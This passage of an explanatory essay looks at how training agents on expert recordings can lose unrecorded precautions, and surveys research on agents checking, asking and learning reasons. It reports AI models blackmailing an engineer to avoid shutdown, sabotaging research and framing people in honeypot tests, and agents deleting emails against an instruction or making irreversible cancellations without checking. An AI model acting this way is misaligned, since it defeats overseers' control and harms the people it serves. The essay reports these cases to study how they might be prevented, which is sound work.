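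*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) allows for data that omit both facts the expert knew and disturbances that altered the recorded actions without anyone's knowledge. In its example, an airline's pricing staff know about holidays and big events, but fluctuating costs also change the actual prices without their knowledge. The method uses older parts of the record to remove the effect of the costs. This assumes that the disturbance is simply added to the action and dies away after a known number of steps.

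Those assumptions suit prices better than commands, because nobody can add a small disturbance to a command like `rm`. For the facts that the expert did know, the method can still at best aim for her average behaviour given the history, which is 98% on the administrator's data.

### Learning the hidden fact along the way

The history of a session can sometimes reveal the hidden context. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies a learner that doesn't know the context at first but gets feedback as it acts. The paper's simplest problem has five levers, one of them correct. The expert knows which one and nearly always pulls it. The learner doesn't know, but it receives a usually accurate signal after each pull, so it should be able to find the right lever fairly soon.

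A clone may fail even so. For some settings of the problem, it picks a lever at random and is still pulling it 2,000 turns later, though that lever is correct only one time in five. In the training data, the expert knew the correct lever, so a pull was excellent evidence of which one it was. The clone therefore treats its own first guess as though the expert had made it, and that false evidence outweighs the feedback.

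Language-model agents are exposed to this because they read their own earlier commands before choosing the next one. In the recordings, an expert who stops the last service using an old directory has almost certainly made sure that the directory can be deleted. An agent that stops the service on a guess will see the same command in its own transcript, and may then delete the directory because a deletion followed that command in training.

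Swamy and colleagues prove that a learner can avoid this problem if it trains on its own attempts, either with an expert who says what she would have done at each point or by practising in the real or simulated environment. In the long run it then matches the expert's average performance. The proof requires that the hidden context stays fixed during a session, that the feedback reveals it, and that mistakes are recoverable. A backup query could meet all three conditions, since an unnecessary query does no harm, but deleting the directory to find out whether anyone needs it would not, because the deletion may be permanent.

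In *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021) study a case where the agent can see the hidden fact when it works, but the demonstrations left it out. The agent may still be unable to learn the experts' rule. Suppose the data show deletions in 98% of sessions, and nobody knows how often backups failed while the experts were recording. The data would fit experts who delete only when the backup has finished, at a company where 98% of backups finish, and would fit equally well experts who delete only when the backup has failed, at a company where 98% of them fail. The agent can't tell from the recordings which of these opposite rules the experts followed.

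Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the hidden fact has no effect on what the learner sees next. This is true of `rm`, because the directory disappears and the prompt comes back whether or not a backup exists. They also prove that such a shift does no harm if the hidden fact has no effect on how good the outcome is. An agent that receives a score for its results can learn the right rule despite the shift, but it would still need somewhere safe to practise.

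No person would take seriously the idea of an administrator who waits for the backup to fail. People know what backups are for.

### Doesn't a language model know all this already?

A modern language model has also learned what backups are for, from manuals, forum threads and accounts of disasters like GitLab's. If someone asks it how to delete a database directory safely, it will recommend confirming the backup first. The results above describe a learner with no such background. So perhaps the recordings only have to teach a model how a particular workplace does things, and its general knowledge will make it cautious.

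That is a good objection, and it rules out the experts who delete when the backup has failed. It helps less with the administrator, because she relied on a fact about one backup on one evening, and a model could not learn from earlier reading whether that backup had finished. General knowledge protects the directory only if it very reliably leads the agent to look or ask. On the figures above, an agent that checks in a fraction c of its runs makes 19.6 × (1 − c) wrong deletions per 1,000. To make fewer than one, it has to check about 95% of the time, or 99% where a tenth of deletions are unsafe.

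Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, come closest to testing whether agents do this. They first prove that, however an agent was trained, if everything it is allowed to read looks the same in a safe situation and an unsafe one, it will act equally often in both before it asks its first question. Their experiments use tasks such as cancelling the flight reservation of a customer named Sophia Silva, when there may be two reservations under that name and the cancellation is irreversible. The agent's instructions stated only its role.

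The team varied how much the search tool revealed. When it listed both reservations, 36 agents built on earlier models acted in 20% of runs. When it returned one reservation and a count of two, they acted in 54% of runs, even though most could report the count correctly if asked. When given the count, the newest models available that October, Claude Opus 5.5 and two from the GPT-6 family, always opened the second reservation and never cancelled.

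When the tool returned one reservation and gave no hint of another, the newest models cancelled it in 93% to 100% of runs, about as often as when only one existed. Zhao and colleagues point out that this condition tests the tool more than the model, since an agent that trusted the tool's description had no reason for suspicion. Deleting the old directory is often similar, because its files look the same in a listing whether or not a copy exists elsewhere. The agent can do better only if it thinks of the backup system unprompted and has permission to query it.

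Telling an agent to be careful has limited value in such a case. Zhao and colleagues added a line to the earlier agents' instructions that restricted them to what the user's words authorised. When there were two reservations and the count was visible, the agents then acted in 9% of runs instead of 54%. But most of them also became much less willing to act when there was only one reservation. When nothing signalled the second reservation, the line made each agent about as hesitant with one reservation as with two, so, like the clone, the agents showed roughly the right amount of caution but at the wrong times.

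One of their results is more encouraging. Some requests included a reason that the agent could check, such as a user asking it to delete a folder and saying the folder was empty. When the folder's record showed an item inside, the earlier agents deleted the folder in 28% of runs if the user had claimed it was empty and in 67% if the user had claimed nothing. The newest models never acted on a false claim. An agent may therefore be more likely to check a fact when somebody states it, but nobody did so for the administrator's deletion. Stating a reason doesn't always help, though. When users insisted that there was only one reservation, the earlier agents became more likely to cancel it.

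### Will the agent ask?

If an agent can't get a missing fact from any tool, it has to ask someone, and agents are still poor at this. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), simulated users left out some of their requirements, mostly in tasks that asked for information. On those tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model asked in more than 5%. Of 609 questions from all the models, 24% were about something the user had left out and 53% were about something the user had already stated.

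Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, found that four leading models chose their questions almost as badly in 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers. The models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that would change the best plan, and 32% to 41% of similar-sounding facts that wouldn't. With facts missing, their first plans were unworkable on 58% to 98% of the tasks, against 5% to 28% when they had all the facts from the start. The models could mostly plan well enough, but they didn't know which missing facts were important, and knowing that is much of what the administrator gains from experience.

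Timing also matters when an action can't be undone. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave incomplete workplace tasks to models that are now at least a generation old. GPT-5.2 asked something in 52% of sessions, but its first question came on average 43% of the way through. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, each with one task the agent should carry out and a slightly altered version it should not. The best model got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. Some agents cancelled a flight before discovering that there was no suitable replacement, and only then reported a problem. Newer models would presumably score higher, given how much they improved on the reservation tasks.

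Benchmarks may also miss the kind of case an administrator faces. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), which tests agents on operations work, counts an instruction as underspecified if it lacks the context needed to act with confidence, "leaving the correct operation, object, or scope unstated". A request to delete a specific directory on a specific server includes all three and omits only whether tonight is a safe time to do it.

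An employer can tell the agent to ask before acting. On the action tasks in *PersonaCUABench*, agents asked in 78% of the cases where the user wanted to review things beforehand, compared with 16% where the user told them to act. But the instruction works only while the agent still has it. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes how an agent called OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to a safety director at Meta's superintelligence lab, although she had told it to wait for her approval. By her account, the agent had condensed its conversation history to save space, and the summary left out her instruction, so the agent no longer had it when it deleted the emails.

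An agent's notes can also mislead it when they are out of date. *StateWise* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that has noted that a branch, a line of work in a shared code repository, is unprotected. Someone then protects the branch, but the agent relies on its note and overwrites the branch's history. A quick read-only query would have shown that the branch was now protected. The administrator's memory that nobody uses the old directory could go out of date in the same way.

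### What training on the recordings might do to existing caution

So the newest models already tend to investigate when something looks wrong, and training on the recordings could weaken this useful habit. Based on the averaging result, the model's rate of checking should fall with enough training towards the rate in the recordings, which was 15% in the example, though light training might leave the habit almost intact. None of the experiments described here measured this for operations work, so they don't show how many recordings it would take to weaken the habit.

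Research on factual questions offers a rough parallel to the deletion. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) reports that models trained on answers they had no way of knowing learned these examples slowly and, as they did, became steadily more likely to make up answers to other questions. In both cases, the model learns to respond confidently without the information that would justify the response. The parallel may not be exact, because *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes the effect to models forgetting facts they used to know, not to their learning to answer without grounds, though forgetting a careful habit would be about as bad.

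Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that a model facing an unfamiliar question tends to respond the way its training examples responded to unfamiliar questions. It guesses if those examples gave confident answers, but when the researchers changed the answers to "I don't know", it learned to say that instead. A developer could similarly edit the administrator's recordings to replace an unexplained deletion with a query or a question to a colleague, but would first have to find the deletions that rested on something the model couldn't see.

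## Can the missing checks be worked out from the record afterwards?

A developer looking for deletions that depended on something unrecorded can start with the recordings. An administrator's pauses might show where she stopped to check something, and the things she never does might reveal a rule she follows. A language model could also infer her probable reason for each command from the session. Any of these methods would be far cheaper than interviewing her about thousands of tasks, and several teams already use models to write such reasons on a large scale.

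### Pauses, corrections and abandoned lines

Research on surgeons offers some support for the idea that caution shows in timing. Carol-anne Moulton, a surgeon in Toronto, and her colleagues studied how experienced surgeons break from their routine pace to concentrate at hard moments in an operation. Sometimes they stop completely. At other times they ask for quiet or keep working with closer attention, which probably wouldn't show up in timing data.

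An administrator may also hesitate before a dangerous command, but a developer can't recognise an unusual hesitation without knowing how long the gaps between commands usually are. *Testing a priority-based queue model with Linux command histories* (Baek, Kim and Kim, 2008) measured these gaps in seven history files from two of its authors and four other people. The largest file held about 93,000 commands typed over 11 months, with an average gap of about five minutes and a longest gap of nearly 13 days.

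In most of the files, the lengths of the gaps roughly followed a power law with an exponent of 1.5, which means that quadrupling a length halves the number of gaps that exceed it. If 1,000 gaps are longer than ten seconds, about 500 are longer than 40 seconds and 250 are longer than 160. So there is no natural cut-off between ordinary pauses and special ones.

One person supplied a file from his own desktop computer and another from a remote server, and the gaps in the two files looked quite different. Baek and colleagues presume that he preferred to work on his own machine. During a long gap in the server file, he may therefore have been busy working elsewhere.

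The gap between two commands in a history also includes the time the earlier command took to run. If an administrator types something 40 minutes after starting a backup, she may have been watching it or away from her desk. A session recording is better because it shows when the prompt reappeared, when she began typing and when she pressed Enter. The most interesting pause is between the last character and Enter, when the command is complete and she only has to decide whether to run it.

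Even that pause is weak evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she makes a final check before half of her deletions. She pauses for more than five seconds in 40% of those cases, and also in 25% of the others, because the phone rings or she is reading something in another window. A long pause then raises the probability that she checked from 50% to only 62%, and the lack of one lowers it to 44%. Reading a server's name takes a fraction of a second, so her glance at the prompt would hardly affect the timing.

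Pauses averaged over hundreds of commands would be more useful than any single pause. If an administrator regularly waits longer before `rm -rf` than before a harmless command of the same length, she is probably doing something in that time. The timing would not show what she looked at, but an interviewer could ask her.

Corrections are more specific. If she types a deletion, cancels it, runs `hostname` and types the deletion again, she almost certainly doubted which server she was on. If she adds `_old` to a path before pressing Enter, she noticed that the path was wrong. But rereading a command leads to a correction only when she finds a mistake. If she rereads every deletion and mistypes one in fifty, the recording will contain one correction and 49 clean lines that look the same as lines nobody reread.

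Developers also tend to remove this evidence when they prepare data for training. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 22,625 recorded desktop tasks. A single task can produce thousands of low-level events, so the team's software merges consecutive key presses into one piece of text and keeps only the start and end of each mouse movement. That makes sense for teaching an agent where to click and what to type, but it discards the typing rhythm.

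### Inferring rules from what experts never do

If an administrator has freed disk space hundreds of times without ever using a certain quick but dangerous method, she is probably avoiding it on purpose. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm. Inverse reinforcement learning usually works out people's goals from their behaviour, but Scobee and Sastry take the goal as known and look for the prohibitions that best explain the behaviour. They tested the method on simulated data and on recordings of people navigating around an obstacle.

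The method assumes that people tend to choose actions that serve the goal well, though not always the best ones. Let R(ξ) measure how well a sequence of actions ξ serves the goal, and let C be a set of prohibitions. The probability of a sequence that C allows is

P(ξ | C) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C)

Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all the sequences C allows. Each new prohibition shrinks this sum by removing terms. Everything people did then becomes more probable, as long as they never broke the prohibition.

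Suppose an administrator has had to free disk space ten times and has never deleted the database's transaction log, the files the database needs to recover from a crash. Deleting the log is quick, so assume that someone who cared only about speed would do it half the time. Her ten sessions are then 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as probable if she has a rule against deleting the log as they are if she cares only about speed, and the algorithm would infer that she has the rule.

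Reformatting the whole disk is at least as dangerous, but it is so disruptive that the same careless person would choose it only 1% of the time. Assuming it is forbidden therefore makes the ten sessions only 1.1 times as probable. If the careless person would choose an action with probability p, assuming it is forbidden makes n sessions without it 1/(1 − p)ⁿ times as probable. About 690 sessions would be needed to provide as much evidence about reformatting as ten provide about the transaction log. The algorithm therefore learns mainly about actions that a careless person would often choose but the people recorded avoided.

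*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an algorithm that starts with no prohibitions and repeatedly adds the one that makes the demonstrations most probable. Forbidding any action that never appears in the data improves the fit at least slightly, so an unrestrained algorithm would forbid everything the administrator had not yet done. To prevent this, the algorithm can subtract a penalty that grows with the number of prohibitions, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) extends the method to continuous motion, such as that of a swinging pendulum, by dividing the motion into a table of separate states.

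These methods require knowing what else the person could have done and how attractive each alternative was. This is manageable when the person is walking around an obstacle and has only a few directions to choose from. But an administrator can type almost anything into a shell, and nobody has a list of the shortcuts that tempted them at the time. A developer could ask a general-purpose language model what a person in a hurry would type. But the model's answer might include some of the same precautions the expert took, and the comparison would then miss them.

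The basic method also assumes that the demonstrations never break the rules. GitLab's engineers surely had a rule against emptying the main database's directory, but one of them did so by accident. That session would have a probability of zero under the rule, so if it were in the data, the algorithm would have to reject the rule.

The administrator's rule for the old database directory refers to the backup, which her recording doesn't mention. Her employer could add the backup system's log and check whether she ever deleted anything after a failed backup. If 2% of backups fail, someone who ignored them would still have a 13% chance of making 100 deletions without one following a failure. That chance would fall to 1% after nearly 230 deletions. Even if she never deleted anything after a failed backup, she might not have asked about the backup, because her manager may send her these requests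 only after it has finished.

### Reasons written afterwards by a model

Reconstructed reasoning is a rationale that someone else, usually a language model, writes afterwards for an action the expert took. He, Jin and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use*, call their version thought completion. Two people spent a day recording 312 tasks on Windows computers. For each step, the team gave a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the following material:

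1. the description of the task
2. the person's earlier actions, with the reasons the model had already written for them
3. the action the person took at this step
4. a screenshot from the moment of the action, with red marks where the person clicked or dragged

Although the model was given the action the person had taken, it was instructed to "recreate your thought process behind a specific action" in the first person, as if it had not acted yet. It was not to use hindsight or mention the red marks.

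Because the model reads its earlier reasons, a mistake can spread. If it wrongly wrote at one step that the administrator had confirmed the backup, it would treat that as fact at the next step.

He and colleagues then had the same model suggest nine other actions at every step, each with its own reasoning, and added these to the training data without carrying them out. On 141 Windows tasks, the model they started from succeeded 14.9% of the time. Training on the human actions with reconstructed thoughts raised this to 17.2%, and adding the suggested actions raised it to 36.0%.

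The final agent was better at checking and correcting its work. But nine-tenths of its training steps came from Claude, and nearly all of the improvement came when those steps were added. The agent probably learned most of its checking from Claude rather than from the two human demonstrators. The study by He and colleagues didn't include a version trained on the human actions without the thoughts, so we can't tell how much of the smaller gain, from 14.9% to 17.2%, came from the thoughts.

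Wang and colleagues come closer to such a comparison. A model they trained directly on their recorded screens and actions completed only 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of desktop work. They then added reasoning in three stages. One model call, the reflector, compared the screens before and after each action and marked wrong or redundant steps. Another, the generator, wrote the reasoning, and a third tidied up the description of the task. Their largest model reached 45.0% on a revised version of the test. Wang and colleagues say the reflective reasoning was an important cause of their gains, but they also changed how many past screenshots the model saw and mixed in other training text, so the rise from 4.4% to 45.0% is not due to the added reasoning alone.

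The reflector could make caution harder to preserve, because training ignores the steps it marks as redundant. A check often changes nothing, so an administrator who runs `hostname` when the prompt already shows the server's name, or lists the same directory twice, may seem to be wasting a step.

Nayak and colleagues used this procedure, with a newer Claude model, to write the 497 words per step in CUA-Suite. On average, 157 of those words describe the screen, 18 describe the action, 127 reflect on its result, and 194, less than half, explain why the expert chose it.

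Speech can give a model more information to infer from. *VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) turned 39,000 YouTube tutorial videos into 1.52 million training steps. Its software found each click or keystroke and worked out details such as where the click landed. GPT-5 then wrote an inner monologue of four to eight sentences based on the action, the screens before and after it, and a transcript of what the presenter said within a minute of it.

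If a microphone had recorded the administrator's colleague telling her about the backup during that minute, this method could have connected the remark to the deletion. But GPT-5's instructions were to treat speech as "a weak hint for why" and to prefer the images if the two conflicted. That works for tutorials, where the presenter usually clicks what the task requires. For the deletion, the remark would have explained why she ran the command, while the images would have shown only a prompt and the command itself.

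Some of the monologues also explain actions that never happened, because the software misreads some actions and a model asked to explain a misread click will usually give an explanation anyway. Reviewers checked 500 of the software's readings of clicks, typing and other actions and judged 66% of them correct.

Adding the video data raised success on the revised OSWorld test from 9.3% to 15.8%, and adding only half of the videos raised it to 13.3%. Lu and colleagues varied only the amount of data and never removed the monologues, so these results can't isolate the effect of the reasons either.

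*KUPAS MASTER*, the Chinese system that combines work records with interviews, tracks the source of each reason more carefully, storing direct observations, practitioners' own accounts and the model's suggestions separately. If a reason is missing, the record is supposed to mark it as missing, and someone can look for a document or ask the practitioner. Reasons a model infers from behaviour remain "candidate explanations" until someone reviews them.

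This would work well for the administrator's deletion. The command would count as an observation, "my colleague said the backup had finished" as her account, and "she probably checked the server's name" as a suggestion. But reviewing takes time. In the company's reported sample, the automated part of the review had covered 818 candidate items. People had finished verifying nine of them, and another 331 were waiting.

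### Can a model explain experts better than they can?

The best evidence for reconstruction comes from mathematics teaching. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) compared guidance that a model drew from experts' behaviour with guidance from interviews with experts.

The data consisted of 700 excerpts from text conversations between tutors and children in the first five years of school. Each excerpt ended with a pupil's mistake and was paired with two replies, one from a novice tutor and one that an expert said they would have given. The researchers who assembled this collection had also interviewed four expert tutors, using cognitive task analysis, and turned the answers into a three-step framework. A tutor first identifies the type of error, then chooses a strategy, then identifies the intention behind it.

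Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of the conversations and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. It produced a list of steps, such as acknowledging the pupil's effort, asking probing questions and checking that the pupil had understood. The version the researchers gave to novices had eight steps.

In one experiment, GPT-4o used each set of guidance to respond to 122 mistakes it had not seen. It also scored the responses from 0 to 10 for how useful, caring and human-sounding they were. Responses based on the conversations scored on average about 0.25 points higher than those based on the interviews, and 0.68 points higher than the experts' own replies.

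In another experiment, 456 people who had never tutored mathematics wrote the replies. Without guidance, they scored 0.84 points below the experts. With the framework from the interviews, they scored 0.43 points below, and with the guidance from the conversations, they scored about the same as the experts (0.09 points above, well within the margin of error).

Other models gave broadly similar results, except an older, weaker one, which did worse with its own guidance than with the experts' framework. Eight experienced tutors rated a sample of replies, and their ratings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's (a correlation of 0.71 overall, but 0.54 for usefulness).

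GPT-4o's advantage over the interviewed experts was mostly in tone. The novices' replies became much more caring, but the difference in usefulness was small enough to be chance in both experiments. Tutors following GPT-4o's list were supposed to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort and end with encouragement, while encouragement was one of many options in the experts' framework. When Cho and colleagues made GPT-4o fit its guidance into three steps, like the experts' framework, its advantage was no longer statistically significant in either experiment. At least part of the result may therefore come from comparing a practical checklist with a framework that was harder to follow.

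Two sets of general tutoring tips from university websites also scored about as well overall as the guidance from the conversations, though they were less useful for correcting the mathematics. That difference is probably the best sign that the model had learned something specific from the experts.

Command logs are a much harder case than tutoring conversations. A tutor's reply contains much of the tutor's skill, because the encouragement and the hint are in the words. The experts were also answering written excerpts, so they presumably knew little about each pupil that the model didn't. Cho and colleagues used only 122 of the 280 available conversations in their test, because the others didn't include enough of the original mathematics problem. An administrator's recording nearly always lacks some needed information, so the same rule would exclude nearly every session, including the deletion.

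Their method may still work for checks that appear in the recording. From thousands of sessions with output, a model could probably detect that experienced engineers look at a configuration file before restarting a service and that novices don't. It could then turn this into written advice, even if none of the engineers had thought to mention it. But a novice and an expert may type the same command to delete a directory, and comparing the two lines would not show the expert's caution.

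### One command, several reasons

Bayes' rule shows why the command can't settle the matter:

P(reason | command, recording) ∝ P(command | reason, recording) × P(reason | recording)

If several reasons would have led to the same command, seeing the command does not change their relative probabilities. Whoever writes the rationale then has to rely on a prior belief about how administrators think.

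Suppose a record contains 1,000 deletions with no visible check. In 600 of them the administrator checked out of view, in 250 she had a good reason not to check, and in 150 she was careless and lucky. A model that always writes the most likely explanation will write that she checked in all 1,000 cases, and it will be wrong in 400. Each explanation would still sound sensible when read alone. If anything, a completed deletion is slight evidence that she didn't check, because administrators who check sometimes decide not to delete.

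Even a better model would lack the information to identify the 400 cases that were different. More context would help if it differed between those cases and the rest, as a chat message about the backup might.

For many of these deletions, an honest rationale would be that the reason is unknown. The instructions from He and colleagues, and those from Lu and colleagues, give the model no way to write that. The instructions for VideoAgentTrek even tell it to "avoid hedging". *KUPAS MASTER* warns that "Missing logs do not prove compliance", and a rationale that a model writes to fill the gap doesn't prove it either.

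### How to test a reconstruction

A direct test of whether the reasons are true needs some sessions in which researchers know what the expert checked. They could ask administrators to think aloud, or interview them right after each deletion, and withhold those accounts from the model that writes the reasons. Higher scores on ordinary computer tasks would not show that the reasons were true, because an invented reason might still help a model choose the right button.

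The scoring would have to count false credit separately. In the example above, a model that always predicts a check would find all 600 real ones, but it would also add 400 that never happened. The test should also include pairs of sessions with identical recordings, where the administrator had heard about the backup in only one of them. For both sessions, the correct answer is that the recording doesn't show whether the administrator had heard.

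Asking the administrator whether a reconstructed reason is correct would be easier, but like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, she might sincerely accept one that only sounds plausible. Researchers could test for this by including reasons they know are false, such as a check of a status page that was down that day, and counting how many she accepts.

The most convincing test would use the rationale to predict what the administrator does next time. If she deleted the directory because the prompt showed the standby server, she should stop when it shows the main one. Researchers could set up copies of both servers, give her a series of routine deletions, and connect her to the copy of the main server for one of them.

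## Does training on reasons as well as actions make agents more careful?

Collecting true reasons is worthwhile only if training on them changes what an agent does. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has produced the best evidence that it can. In 2025 its researchers put AI models from several companies in fictional dilemmas and found that some would, for example, blackmail an engineer to prevent their own shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour out.

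They tested models with three honeypots, which are staged situations where a model could advance its assigned goal by doing something wrong. The wrong act was blackmail in one, sabotaging research in another and framing someone for a crime in the third. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over the three.

The team first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI assistant resisted the temptation in similar situations, but the rate fell only to 15%. The team then generated new sets of responses with extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to act transparently, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant resisted in these transcripts too, but it was more likely to reason openly about the ethics of its choice. Training on the best set cut the rate to about 3%. The results were similar when the team repeated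 some of the measurements with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each set, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

Even the less effective transcripts gave far more explanation than a shell history does. In the one that Kutasov and colleagues print, the assistant analyses its situation at some length and rejects sabotage because it "would compromise my integrity". In the example from the better set, the assistant says more about ethical obligations and also plans to document the problem and raise it through proper channels. The experiment therefore compares thin reasoning with fuller reasoning, and the assistant may also have behaved better in the fuller transcripts.

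The honeypots also differ from the administrator's deletion in what the model could see. An assistant that reads about an engineer's affair in his emails can recognise from them that blackmail would be wrong, but if the administrator's backup had failed, nothing on the screen would have shown that the deletion was wrong.

### Advice on other people's dilemmas

The team got the rate down to about 1% by training on more honeypot transcripts, about 85 million tokens (words or pieces of words). They then matched that rate with only 3 million tokens from a quite different dataset, called "difficult advice". In these conversations, the person talking to the assistant faces the dilemma, and the assistant gives advice without using tools or having anything of its own at stake.

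One of the conversations is fairly close to operations work. A security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to affect more of the network without human approval. The existing limit is 10% of capacity, set after an automated response cut off 47,000 customers in 2019. The assistant says it doesn't know enough about the grid to recommend a number, and first asks why the 2019 response failed. An employer would want an agent to respond similarly to a deletion request that left out the state of the backup.

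In the last step of producing the dataset, Claude rewrote each reply to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how the company wants Claude to think and behave. Without this step, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of runs instead of about 1%. The rewriting may have improved the advice as well as the reasons for it, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons either.

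The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment than the models trained on honeypots. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in its released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on the honeypot scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. An agent trained only on careful uses of `rm` might likewise learn to check before running `rm` but still drop a database table without checking.

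### Explaining the rules before showing the behaviour

A developer can also teach the reasons separately from the demonstrations. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on synthetic documents discussing a specification, a written account of how a model should behave and why. They then fine-tuned the models on demonstrations.

The simplest experiment used opinions about cheese. The demonstrations expressed preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, that would suit someone who values affordable things or someone who favours American ones. One model was first trained on documents that attributed these preferences to affordability, and another on documents that attributed them to American culture. Both were then trained on the same cheese conversations. Afterwards, the first model tended to prefer cheaper items in areas such as art and transport,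 while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

The administrator's recordings are ambiguous in the same way. Her deletions fit both the rule "delete old directories when the disk is full" and the rule "delete only what you could restore". Documents explaining the second rule might lead a model to interpret the same commands differently, and an employer could write them without interviewing anyone about individual sessions.

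Li and colleagues also tried the method on dilemmas like Anthropic's. Their demonstrations were short conversations, but in the test the model worked as a company's email agent and found out it might be replaced. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour for two open models.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before either kind of training | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
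| Specification documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The advantage of the documents depended partly on the number of demonstrations. With up to 80,000, Qwen3-32B did about as well when trained only on demonstrations with reasoning, and both methods brought misbehaviour close to zero. The documents may therefore matter most to developers with few demonstrations, as is likely for anyone who has to interview administrators to get them.

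Another comparison started from five rules and added either an explanation of the values behind each one or a longer list of more detailed rules. Both additions improved the models' behaviour. Explanations did more to stop models from twisting a rule to justify something harmful. On Qwen2.5-32B, this kind of reasoning fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with extra rules. For deletions, this supports telling an agent why it should check the backup, though detailed rules seem to be a reasonable substitute.

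Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about Claude's constitution, combined with fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well on practice tasks. But they don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if the scoring rewarded cheating. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that training on synthetic documents does not protect a model against the wider misbehaviour that can follow from learning to cheat.

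Rewards, as well as explanations, can make good behaviour spread. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for beneficial conduct in realistic scenarios and found improvements well outside the areas covered in training.

Some evidence suggests that learned caution can survive later training. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), agents using simulated tools were trained first for safety and then for helpfulness, and they kept 84% of the safety gains. This makes it a little less likely that training on the administrator's recordings would erase an agent's habit of checking, but the helpfulness training did not use recordings of expert deletions that leave out the checks.

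### Careful behaviour that didn't carry over

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, ran an experiment much closer to behaviour cloning on an administrator's commands. Their agents entered customer records in a simulated web browser. The teacher, GPT-5.2, did the same tasks in two versions. The unsafe version's instructions contained only the task, while the safe version's added seven rules, such as warning the user before entering a phone number that didn't have ten digits or before saving personal information.

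Each teacher produced 270 successful recordings, nine for each of 30 tasks. The student, a small language model with about a billion parameters, trained on 168 of them, seven for each of 24 tasks. The researchers used the other two recordings of each of those tasks to test it on familiar work, and the remaining six tasks to test it on new work. The student saw the task, the web page and the earlier actions, and learned to produce the teacher's next action, such as a click or a warning message. It never saw the seven rules, so it had to work out from the examples when to give a warning.

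The team ran similar experiments with a simulated quadcopter (a small drone with four rotors). One safe teacher avoided forbidden regions and another was prepared for sudden pushes. The record-keeping agent's error is the percentage of its actions that differed from the teacher's, while the quadcopter's error is measured on a separate scale.

| Agent | Teacher | Error on familiar tasks | Error on new tasks |
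|---|---|---|---|
| Record-keeping | Safe | 16.48 | 25.94 |
| Record-keeping | Unsafe | 15.77 | 16.93 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, avoids regions | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, handles pushes | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Quadcopter | Unsafe | 0.33 | 24.81 |

On familiar tasks, the record-keeping students copied the two teachers about equally well. On new tasks, error rose by more than nine points for the safe teacher's student and by just over one point for the other student. An employer who tested an agent only on the tasks in its training data would have missed the problem.

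An action counted as correct only if it matched the teacher's exactly. A student that gave a suitable warning in different words would presumably have been marked wrong, and new tasks may call for new wording. The scores therefore don't show how often the students failed to warn at all. The team repeated the training eight times, but there were only six new tasks.

Slutzky and colleagues attribute the gap to the complexity of safe behaviour. They prove that, for a simple kind of control system and under certain conditions, a small change in the task can require a much larger change in the safe controller than in the unsafe one. A learner copying the safe controller therefore has more to get right in situations that fall between its examples. The quadcopter results support this explanation, because a controller that sets rotor speeds has no unstated reasons that a recording could omit.

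The record-keeping agent might have had a different problem, because someone could have written each of its rules in a sentence. To separate the explanations, researchers could train three students on the same 168 safe recordings:

1. The first would get only the actions, as before.
2. The second would also get a true reason before each warning, such as "this phone number has nine digits and needs ten".
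3. The third would get text of the same length that described the page without giving a reason.

All three students would then do the six new tasks, and the researchers would score whether they warned the user at the right moments, however they worded the warning. If only the second student did much better, the lack of reasons would explain much of the failure. If it did no better than the others, complexity would be the more likely cause. The two explanations may overlap, because a good reason might help by making the safe behaviour simpler to describe. Slutzky and colleagues suggest looking for ways to represent tasks and safety that simplify the relationship between them.

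### Learning from rejected actions

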